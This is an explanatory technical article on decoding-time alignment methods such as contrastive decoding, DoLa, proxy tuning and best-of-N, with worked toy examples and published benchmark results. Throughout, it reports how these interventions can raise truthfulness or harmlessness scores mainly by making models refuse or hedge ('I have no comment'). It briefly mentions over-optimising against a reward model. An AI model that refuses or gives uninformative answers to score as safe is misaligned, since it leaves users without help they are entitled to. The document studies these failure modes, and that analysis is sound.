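# Safety, truthfulness and helpfulness when alignment methods change how a language model decodes

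## How a language model generates text and where an intervention can act

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. A separate procedure, decoding, turns these probabilities into text by picking one token, appending it to the text, and running the network again. Developers usually make a model safer or more truthful by training it further, which changes its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Some alignment methods leave the weights alone and change how the model generates text. These decoding-time interventions can reduce false or harmful answers, but they often make the model less helpful because it refuses or hedges more. Nearly all published measurements of this loss of helpfulness come from open-weight models, which anyone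 can download, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### From logits to text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, asked several sizes of the model GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest answered with seven years of bad luck. Imagine a toy model that can begin its answer with only four tokens: "Seven" (which leads to "Seven years of bad luck"), "It" ("It breaks"), "I" ("I have no comment") and "Purple" (nonsense). The network gives each token a raw score, its logit. Here the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

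p(token) = exp(logit / T) ÷ [sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens]

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.48, so the probability of "Seven" is 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scaled logits and concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, while raising it makes the distribution more even.

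| First token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.731 |
| It | 1 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.276 | 0.269 |
| I | 0 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Purple | −1 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0 |

The last column shows top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.8, "Seven" is not enough on its own, at 0.644. Adding "It" brings the total to 0.881, so the method keeps those two tokens and divides their probabilities by 0.881, giving 0.731 and 0.269. The cut removes tokens like "Purple". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, each improbable but together likely enough to make a long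 text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2 without a cut produced incoherent prose, while searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive loops.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. Because greedy decoding gives the same output every time, it is the usual baseline for experiments on short answers. It also makes scores change abruptly. The toy model gives the false answer on every run, although "It" has almost a quarter of the probability, and a modest change in two logits would change the answer on every run.

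Changing the sampling settings alone can remove errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example with four candidate tokens, three English words and the Chinese word for "fox", which has a probability of 0.162. Halving the temperature or lowering the top-p threshold to 0.7 prevents the Chinese word from being sampled. An experiment that changes both the temperature and the alignment method therefore cannot show which one helped.

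### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text. If its training text often links broken mirrors with bad luck, "Seven" gets a high logit because it is a likely continuation, so a model that predicts text better may be less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, Lin and colleagues found the largest model 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. After such training, "It" may already have a higher logit than "Seven" before any intervention.

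Several of the largest reported gains came from base or lightly tuned models, where an intervention may partly supply what instruction tuning would have supplied anyway. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that steered Qwen3 base models approach or surpass their instruction-tuned versions in several settings. This is useful if no tuned version exists, but it is little evidence of what steering would add to a tuned model. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, started from stronger models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 61.1% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 76.1%.

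### Three places to intervene

An intervention can act most directly on the token probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of "It" raises its probability from 0.237 to 0.696 and lowers that of "Seven" to 0.256, so greedy decoding produces "It breaks". Real methods compute a new adjustment at every step, often by contrasting two probability distributions. They need the model's log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) across the vocabulary, a way to change them before the next token is chosen, and in many cases a second model to supply the contrast.

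An intervention can instead leave the probabilities alone and choose among candidates. In best-of-K sampling, the model draws K answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the toy model draws four answers at T = 1, there is a 66% chance that at least one starts with "It", which the reward model will pick if it gives that answer the highest score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also applies this method to short blocks of tokens, so that selection happens several times within one answer. Choosing among single tokens requires access to the candidates at each step, while ranking whole answers requires only the finished texts and a second model to score them.

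The last place an intervention can act is inside the network, before the logits are computed. Each layer computes vectors of numbers called activations, and an intervention can add a chosen vector to them. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a direction associated with true answers. This requires access to the running network, which in practice means having the weights.

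Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies it as an inference-time method. But it changes the model's input, not the generation procedure.

Training requires computation up front, after which the model generates text at normal speed, but the resulting behaviour is hard to adjust. A decoding-time intervention usually adds computation to every answer, but its operator can change its strength or switch it off for each request.

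Commercial models offer little of the access these methods need. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes three relevant controls for models that support them: a fixed bias added to the logits of chosen tokens, the log-probabilities of at most 20 tokens per position, and up to 128 answers per prompt. These are enough for best-of-K and crude bans on particular words, but not for a method that recomputes the whole distribution at each step.

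Newer models give outsiders less access to decoding. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow them to turn it off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if temperature or top-p is set to a non-default value. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread J_Kvt started on Google's developer forum, a respondent wrote that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. An outsider can still request several complete answers from such a model and rank them.

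Researchers mostly work with models they can download. Mudgal and colleagues are an exception because they worked at Google and could use its PaLM 2-XXS. It is uncertain how far results from small open models carry over to the largest commercial ones. The effects of alignment training, for example, can depend on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that alignment training lowered small models' scores on general language tasks but raised those of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

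### What evaluators mean by helpful, harmless and truthful

Most evaluations measure helpfulness as a preference between answers. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask a model for help with tasks such as writing or planning, showed them two responses at each turn, and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers deliberately left "helpful" undefined. Later studies often replace the crowdworker with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers.

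For harmlessness, the same team told crowdworkers to attack the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and to mark the more harmful response. Harmlessness measured this way is the tendency to avoid such responses when provoked, so it depends heavily on who provokes the model and how.

Truthfulness has the most precise definition of the three. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing that is literally false about the world. "I don't know" counts as truthful, and so does a true statement that doesn't answer the question. They therefore score informativeness separately, meaning whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

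### Why a trade-off is to be expected

A model that replies "I have no comment" to everything is perfectly truthful and never helps anyone commit a crime, but it is useless. Any intervention judged only on truthfulness or harmlessness can improve its score by making a model behave more like this one. This is easy in the toy vocabulary, where adding 3 to the logit of "I", the first word of that reply, raises its probability from 0.087 to 0.657.

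Real models show this pattern too. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Their human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt for the largest GPT-3 changed its truthfulness considerably but hardly affected the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

Sun's test of contrastive decoding, which adjusts token probabilities by comparing two distributions, found the same pattern. On 100 questions put to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, truthful answers rose from 66% to 93%, while informative ones fell from 69% to 61%. Answers that were both went from 59% to 57%, a drop too small to mean much on 100 questions. By subtraction, truthful but uninformative answers grew from 7% to 36%, so the large gain in truthfulness did not produce more usable answers.

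Helpfulness conflicts more directly with harmlessness, because the more obliging answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on one of these qualities, the models did much worse than chance on tests of the other. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger reward models did better. Some tension seems to remain, since *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that optimising both goals together still creates conflict within the reward model. Whether a model counts as less helpful can also depend on the test. In the same paper, reward models trained for harmlessness beat those trained for helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, where a superficially obliging answer is misleading or imprecise.

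### Measuring how far an intervention moves the model

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each token, take the new probability times the natural logarithm of new over old, then add up the results:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum of new × ln(new / old)

Top-p sampling kept two tokens, "Seven" at 0.731 and "It" at 0.269. Adding 2 to the logit of "It" swaps their probabilities. The divergence is the sum of the term for "It", 0.731 × ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 0.731, and the term for "Seven", 0.269 × ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −0.269, which gives 0.462. Adding only 1 would make the tokens equally likely and give a divergence of 0.120, so doubling the added amount nearly quadruples the divergence.

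The drift adds up over a whole answer. A KL of 0.462 at each of 100 tokens comes to about 46, whereas Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to values below 10 per answer, because models beyond that show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. It therefore matters whether a paper reports KL per token or per answer. KL also doesn't measure quality. It measures how much the probabilities have changed, but not whether the change favors "It breaks" or "I have no comment".

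### Real trade-offs and avoidable losses

Two qualities trade off in the strict sense only when no available method or setting improves one without reducing the other. Suppose an intervention makes the toy model truthful by promoting "I". The model becomes less helpful, but this loss is avoidable, because promoting "It" would have displaced the same falsehood and answered the question. For another question, every substantive answer the model can produce may be false. TruthfulQA contains questions whose reference answer is "I have no comment", and on these the model has to give up some helpfulness to be truthful.

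Nobody can try every method, so in practice researchers compare the ones they have. Mudgal and colleagues run each method at many strengths and plot reward against KL divergence. If one method gets more reward at the same divergence, it is better, and the other method's shortfall was avoidable. Several apparent trade-offs have shrunk under this kind of comparison. Bai and colleagues found some of their early models over-cautious and partly fixed them by changing the mix of training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares shifting every token's activations by a fixed amount with shifting only those on the wrong side of a learned boundary. Both approaches substantially corrected the dishonest or dismissive behaviour that malicious instructions had induced, but the selective versions preserved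 general ability better, so some of the damage from uniform steering came from shifting tokens that did not need it.

Once the avoidable losses are gone, someone still has to choose how strongly to intervene. Li and colleagues found no theoretical reason to prefer one strength for their intervention, and they leave the choice to the user, who can raise it if a false answer would be very harmful and keep it lower if helpfulness matters too.

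## Changing token probabilities by contrasting two distributions

Adding 2 to the logit of "It" corrected the toy model's answer about broken mirrors, but someone had to know in advance that this word should come next. A usable method has to find such words automatically, at every step and for any question. Contrastive methods do this by comparing two probability distributions for the next token, one of which should be better, and favouring the tokens that are relatively more probable under the better one.

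### The general rule

Most of these methods are versions of one formula:

score(token) = log p_start(token) + β × [log p_preferred(token) − log p_dispreferred(token)]

Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The starting distribution is the one the model would ordinarily use, and β is the intervention strength, with β = 0 changing nothing. The rule multiplies each token's starting probability by (p_preferred / p_dispreferred)^β and rescales. With β = 1, a token that is four times as likely under the preferred distribution as under the dispreferred one gets four times its former weight before rescaling. Logits can be used in place of log-probabilities because the two differ by the same amount for every token, and softmax cancels that difference.

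The methods differ mainly in where the two distributions come from. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) contrasted a large model with a small one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the small model with an early layer of the large one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) steered a large model with the difference between two small ones, one tuned to follow instructions and one not.

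The methods also differ in whether they keep the starting term. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) keeps it and uses the large model as both the starting and the preferred distribution, which gives (1 + β) × log p_large − β × log p_small. The original contrastive decoding and DoLa drop the starting term and rank tokens by the ratio alone. Dropping the term is more drastic, because the probability the model assigns to a token no longer counts directly, and it requires a safeguard.

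### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility constraint

Contrastive decoding began as a way to generate better long texts. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's should remove these faults from the large model's text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues paired the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B with a 125-million-parameter OPT model, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. On average, human evaluators preferred the resulting text 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

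A ratio of two probabilities is unreliable when both are tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the large model assigned the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet its ratio was higher than that of any sensible continuation. The ratio also fails when both models give the right token a high probability. After "unic", both assigned "orn" about 99%, so the ratio was close to 1 and the obviously correct ending got almost no credit.

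The plausibility constraint addresses both problems. It keeps a token only if the large model gives it at least α times the probability of the top token, and Li, Holtzman and colleagues set α to 0.1. "NetMessage" fails this test. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so the contrast cannot change which token is chosen. When the researchers removed the constraint, the output's score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

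None of this work was about truthfulness, and the early evidence on factual recall was slightly negative. O'Brien and Lewis paired LLaMA-65B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at β = 0.5. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. When they used a 7-billion-parameter model as the smaller one, GSM8K accuracy was lower than with ordinary decoding. Outside LLaMA, they tried only FLAN-T5, whose GSM8K score rose from 16.4% to at most 17.4%.

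### DoLa step by step

DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") compares a network's final prediction with what the same network would have predicted at an earlier layer, so it needs no second model. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, and the most likely tokens are "Seattle" (wrong but famous), "Olympia" (right), "the" and a nonsense token.

A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations to logits, using a component called the vocabulary head. DoLa also applies this head to activations from earlier layers, a technique called early exit, to get a next-token distribution for each of those layers. This works without extra training because the activations change gradually from layer to layer.

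**Choice of layer.** At every token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It measures the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. Suppose the final layer gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01, an early layer gives them 0.60, 0.10, 0.2999 and 0.0001, and a layer in between gives them 0.52, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.01. The divergence from the final layer is 0.083 for the early layer and 0.005 for the one in between, so DoLa contrasts the final layer with the early one.

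The reason for this choice is that a large change after a layer suggests that the later layers added information. Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B often kept changing its prediction in the last layers when the next token was a name or a date, but settled on function words much earlier. They split the layers into two to four groups and used validation data to choose which group to search for each task. The last group worked best for TruthfulQA, and the first for reasoning and long passages.

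For each token, DoLa subtracts the early layer's log-probability from the final layer's to get a log ratio. After softmax, the new probabilities are proportional to the ratios in the table.

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Ratio alone | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.038 | 0.779 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.2999 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
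| nonsense | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.951 | 0 |

**Plausibility constraint.** If DoLa used the ratio alone, the nonsense token would get a probability of 0.95. DoLa therefore applies the same constraint as contrastive decoding, with α = 0.1, which removes every token whose probability is below a tenth of the top token's. The top token has a probability of 0.50, so the threshold is 0.05. This removes the nonsense token, and "Olympia" ends at about 0.78. "Seattle" was the most probable token in both layers, but it ends below "Olympia" because its probability fell between the earlier layer and the final one, while that of "Olympia" quadrupled. If DoLa had used the later candidate layer for the contrast instead, "Olympia" would have reached only 0.43.

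**Repetition penalty.** DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so it lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a penalty factor of 1.2. The penalty improved DoLa's results on two reasoning benchmarks but made ordinary decoding worse on both, so a fair comparison should tune the penalty separately for each method.

The whole procedure is cheap. In the original tests it increased decoding time by 1% to 8%.

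### The original TruthfulQA results

In 2023 Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of the LLaMA base model. They used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to judge whether answers to TruthfulQA were truthful and informative. Contrastive decoding used LLaMA-7B as the small model, so it has no row at that size. "Refused" is the share of "I have no comment" answers.

| Model | Decoding | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) | Refused (%) |
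|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 |
| 7B | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 38.8 | 93.6 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| 13B | Contrastive | 55.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 20.3 |
| 13B | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| 33B | Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| 33B | Contrastive | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| 33B | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| 65B | Ordinary | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
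| 65B | Contrastive | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| 65B | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 |

The 33B rows show why the refusal column is needed. Contrastive decoding raised truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%, but refusals also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%. DoLa cut refusals to 8.2% and truthful answers to 56.4%, but had the best combined score. By subtraction, truthful but uninformative answers fell from about 31% with the ordinary model to 7% with DoLa, while answers containing a falsehood rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the ordinary 33B model replied that it had no comment. With DoLa, it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

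The 7B result is better evidence that DoLa can correct falsehoods. The ordinary model refused only 2.9% of the questions, so a drop in refusals cannot explain much of the rise from 26.9% to 40.8%. DoLa also corrected some individual answers at 33B. For example, ordinary decoding dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, while DoLa gave the correct date, August 2.

The combined scores for contrastive decoding look too high. In all three rows, they equal the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate (0.815 × 0.450 = 0.367 at 33B). In the other rows, the combined score is lower than the product of the two rates, as expected from directly counting answers that are both truthful and informative if refusals are truthful but uninformative. These scores are also close to the lowest value that the two rates allow. If the same is true of contrastive decoding, its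 true combined score would be about 27% at 33B and 33% at 65B, slightly below ordinary decoding at both sizes, and DoLa's lead over it would be larger than published.

However, Chuang and colleagues did not compare DoLa with the best version of contrastive decoding. They used a 7B model as the small model, a size that hurt reasoning in O'Brien and Lewis's tests. They also tried smaller models on GSM8K, where most results still only matched ordinary decoding, but they did not report trying them on TruthfulQA.

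### Chatbot answers and models outside LLaMA

DoLa's paper also tested open-ended helpfulness, using the 80 questions of Vicuna QA, a small chatbot benchmark. GPT-4 compared LLaMA's answers with and without DoLa, and clearly favoured DoLa at 13B and 33B. Separately, the researchers told GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy and rate only grammar and cohesion from 1 to 10. DoLa raised the average from 6.44 to 6.96 at 7B, from 7.06 to 7.98 at 13B and from 6.89 to 7.84 at 33B, and left it almost unchanged at 65B. Smoother writing may therefore explain part of GPT-4's preference for DoLa. In some of the paper's examples, DoLa's answer was detailed but less relevant than LLaMA's ordinary answer. These were all base models, so the results are weak evidence of how DoLa would affect a tuned assistant.

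DoLa's results on models other than LLaMA are mixed. It raised the combined TruthfulQA score of MPT-7B, a MosaicML base model, from 26.6% to 46.0%. On GPT-2 Medium, which has only 335 million parameters, it reduced accuracy on one multiple-choice test of factual text completion from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model stores too little knowledge for the differences between its layers to be useful.

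*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) re-ran DoLa on three newer base models while testing its own method. It also tested the plausibility constraint without the contrast. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Model | Ordinary (%) | Constraint alone (%) | DoLa, early layers (%) | DoLa, late layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 55.0 |
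| Mistral-7B | 53.8 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

DoLa helped only the Llama model, and the constraint alone produced well over half of that gain. On Mistral, the constraint alone hurt slightly more than full DoLa did. These runs probably didn't use plain greedy decoding, because the most probable token always passes the constraint, which would then have had no effect. When a method samples its answers, a test of the contrast therefore needs a baseline with the same constraint. O'Brien and Lewis included such a baseline on GSM8K and found that, with a majority vote over many sampled answers, the full contrast helped but the constraint alone did not.

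All of these are base models. Sun found that DoLa, like contrastive decoding, brought no gain over greedy decoding on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning uses the contrast to transfer the effect of instruction tuning from a small model to a large one. At each step it computes

new logit = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

This is the general rule with β = 1. The term in brackets estimates what tuning would have changed in the large model. The same sum can be regrouped as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the large and small untuned models, which is what greater size contributes. The small models are the guidance models, and all three models must share a vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by applying the subtraction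 to bytes, and reports that a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently outperformed both the untuned model and the small tuned one.

Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B base versions of Llama 2 with the 7B chat and base versions, using greedy decoding.

| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Toxic continuations (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 |
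| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 79.6 |

AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, and the toxicity column comes from ToxiGen, where the prompt is a list of hateful statements that the model should not continue. The gains over the untuned models are very large, but the 7B chat model, which anyone running proxy tuning already has, achieves most of the improvement alone. The steered 70B model beat the 7B chat model by 5.5 points of win rate, 9 points on GSM8K and 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, but still fell far short of the 70B chat model in maths. In programming, where the small expert had specialised training, the steered 13B model did worse than the expert alone.

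Unlike contrastive decoding on LLaMA, proxy tuning made answers more truthful with almost no loss of informativeness. At 70B, truthful answers rose from 60.0% to 92.3%, while informative ones fell from 93.6% to 92.8%. But the words whose probability rose most appear in phrases such as "is a common myth", "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide", which suggests a change in manner more than in knowledge. Liu and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style. No benchmark in the table targets over-refusal, so the results do not show whether the model also refused harmless requests.

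The method needs only the large model's output probabilities, which is less access than most methods require. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 when OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens. This restricted them to multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on those about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### When contrast corrects errors and when it adds caution

Subtracting a worse distribution helps if the worse one makes a larger error in the same direction. Suppose a strong model's logit for "Seattle" is too high by 1 and a weak model's is too high by 2. With β = 0.5, the contrast leaves an error of 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, half the strong model's error. If the weak model's logit is instead too low by 2, the error grows to 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

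In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) state this in general terms, treating both models' errors as random, with the weak model's k times as large as the strong model's. If the errors are perfectly correlated, contrast multiplies the strong model's typical error by 1 − β(k − 1), as long as that number is not negative. If they are independent, it multiplies the error by the square root of (1 + β)² + β²k², which is always greater than 1. For k = 2 and β = 0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 1.8. Extending the calculation to partial correlation shows that, with these values, contrast reduces the error only if the correlation exceeds 0.75. This high threshold explains why researchers usually take both models from one family.

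*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation of contrastive decoding, as extrapolation to a larger model. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the contrast between a large and a small model predicts the logit of a still larger one. On that assumption, O'Brien and Lewis's pair of models, with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, imitates a model of about 430 billion at β = 0.5. The extrapolation can overshoot. In one example, the clues point to bees, and both models give that answer a high probability. Only the larger model also gives "invertebrates" an appreciable probability, so the contrast promotes that word above the obvious answer. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness", and the plausibility constraint only partly prevents it. If the two models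 were trained on different texts, the contrast also exaggerates the differences between those texts.

Another problem with imitating a larger model is that larger base models can be less truthful than smaller ones, as in the GPT-Neo/J family. If the larger model gives a popular myth relatively more probability than the smaller one does, contrasting the two makes the myth even more likely to be generated.

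The formula also raises a token's probability regardless of whether the difference between the distributions reflects knowledge or style. "Olympia" gained because it was four times as likely under the preferred distribution. If the "I" of "I have no comment" were four times as likely, it would gain just as much. Chuang and colleagues suspect that this happened to contrastive decoding on LLaMA. Their prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the 33B model followed instructions better than the 7B one, so subtracting the 7B model would have amplified the refusal. DoLa can have the same problem. In He and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B, contrasting with late layers raised truthful answers from 68.9% to 79.6% but cut informative ones from 92.4% to 75.0%, so the combined score fell by 9 points.

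The effect reverses when the dispreferred distribution is the more hesitant one. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. Their most effective methods contrasted a model that heard the recording with the same model hearing nothing or a noisy version. Without clear sound, Qwen2.5-Omni tended to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry", and the contrast suppressed such openings. It corrected 41% of the errors in which the model had wrongly claimed that there was no audio, 34% of those in which it had guessed or declined to answer, 23% of those with flawed reasoning, and 19% of those in which it had asserted a wrong answer without reasoning. Two other models made almost none of the first two kinds of error and gained little. The study also tested DoLa, which raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average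 on one benchmark from 69.6% to 76.4% but lowered the averages of the other two models.

The percentages come from multiple-choice questions about audio, so they will not transfer to text. Before adopting a contrast, Lin, Huang and colleagues advise sorting a small sample of the model's errors by type, a check that applies to text models as well. For a text model, it would also help to compare how much probability the two distributions give to the opening words of a refusal. If the preferred distribution gives them more, the contrast will push the model towards refusing, whether or not it improves factual accuracy.

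## Choosing tokens or whole answers with a reward model

Contrasting two distributions promotes whatever the preferred one does more often, which can include refusing. A reward model makes the standard explicit by giving each answer a score learned from human preferences. The intervention then shifts the language model's output towards high-scoring answers. This is difficult because reward models usually score finished answers, while a language model writes one token at a time.

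### The target distribution

Most of these methods approximate the same target. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives a complete answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and q(y) its probability after the intervention. The aim is to choose q so as to maximise

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term penalises drift from the original model, and β sets the weight of that penalty. A larger β therefore means a weaker intervention, with strength 1/β, whereas in the contrastive formula a larger β means a stronger one. Without the penalty, the best choice would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however strange it was.

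The solution is the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it as r(y) = β ln[p\*(y) / p(y)] + β ln Z and put this in place of the reward in the objective. The p(y) terms cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ p\*)

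Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at q = p\*.

In the toy model, suppose each first token stands for a complete answer and the reward model gives the scores below.

| Answer | Reward | Original | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks | 1 | 0.237 | 0.662 | 0.909 |
| I have no comment | 0 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
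| Seven years of bad luck | −1 | 0.644 | 0.244 | 0.045 |
| Purple | −2 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

These rewards favour an answer that is both true and useful. If the reward model scored only truthfulness, "It breaks" and "I have no comment" would earn the same reward. Their probabilities would then grow by the same factor, and the model would refuse more often.

### Why nobody can compute it token by token

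The formula applies to complete answers. To generate from p\* one token at a time, a decoder would have to multiply each next token's original probability by a weight:

weight(token) = average of exp(r / β) over everything the original model might write after that token

The token "It" can begin "It breaks" or "It brings bad luck", so its proper weight depends on how often each continuation follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible continuations.

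A good estimate of the average reward would not quite solve the problem either. Suppose β = 1, half of one token's continuations earn a reward of 1 and the other half −1, while every continuation of a second token earns 0. The average reward is 0 for both tokens, but the exact target gives them weights of 1.54 and 1. The riskier token gets more weight because later choices can still steer towards its good continuations.

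Rejection sampling avoids the problem by scoring only complete answers. It draws an answer from the original model, keeps it with probability exp((r − highest possible reward) / β), and otherwise draws again. The answers it keeps follow p\* exactly. In the toy model with β = 1, it keeps 36% of draws, but real reward models have a much wider range of scores. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses rejection sampling as a baseline, sets β to 0.7 and replaces the highest possible reward with a threshold of 12. At that β, an answer scoring 10 points below the threshold has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being kept.

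### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, another name for best-of-K, chooses from N complete answers. It never scores unfinished text, and its compute budget is fixed in advance.

If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-N has a win rate of N / (N + 1) against a single ordinary answer. The N candidates and the ordinary answer all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The ordinary answer therefore wins with probability 1 / (N + 1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time.

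The KL divergence takes one more step. For each answer, let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below it. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of N its density is N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over best-of-N answers, is

ln N − (N − 1) / N

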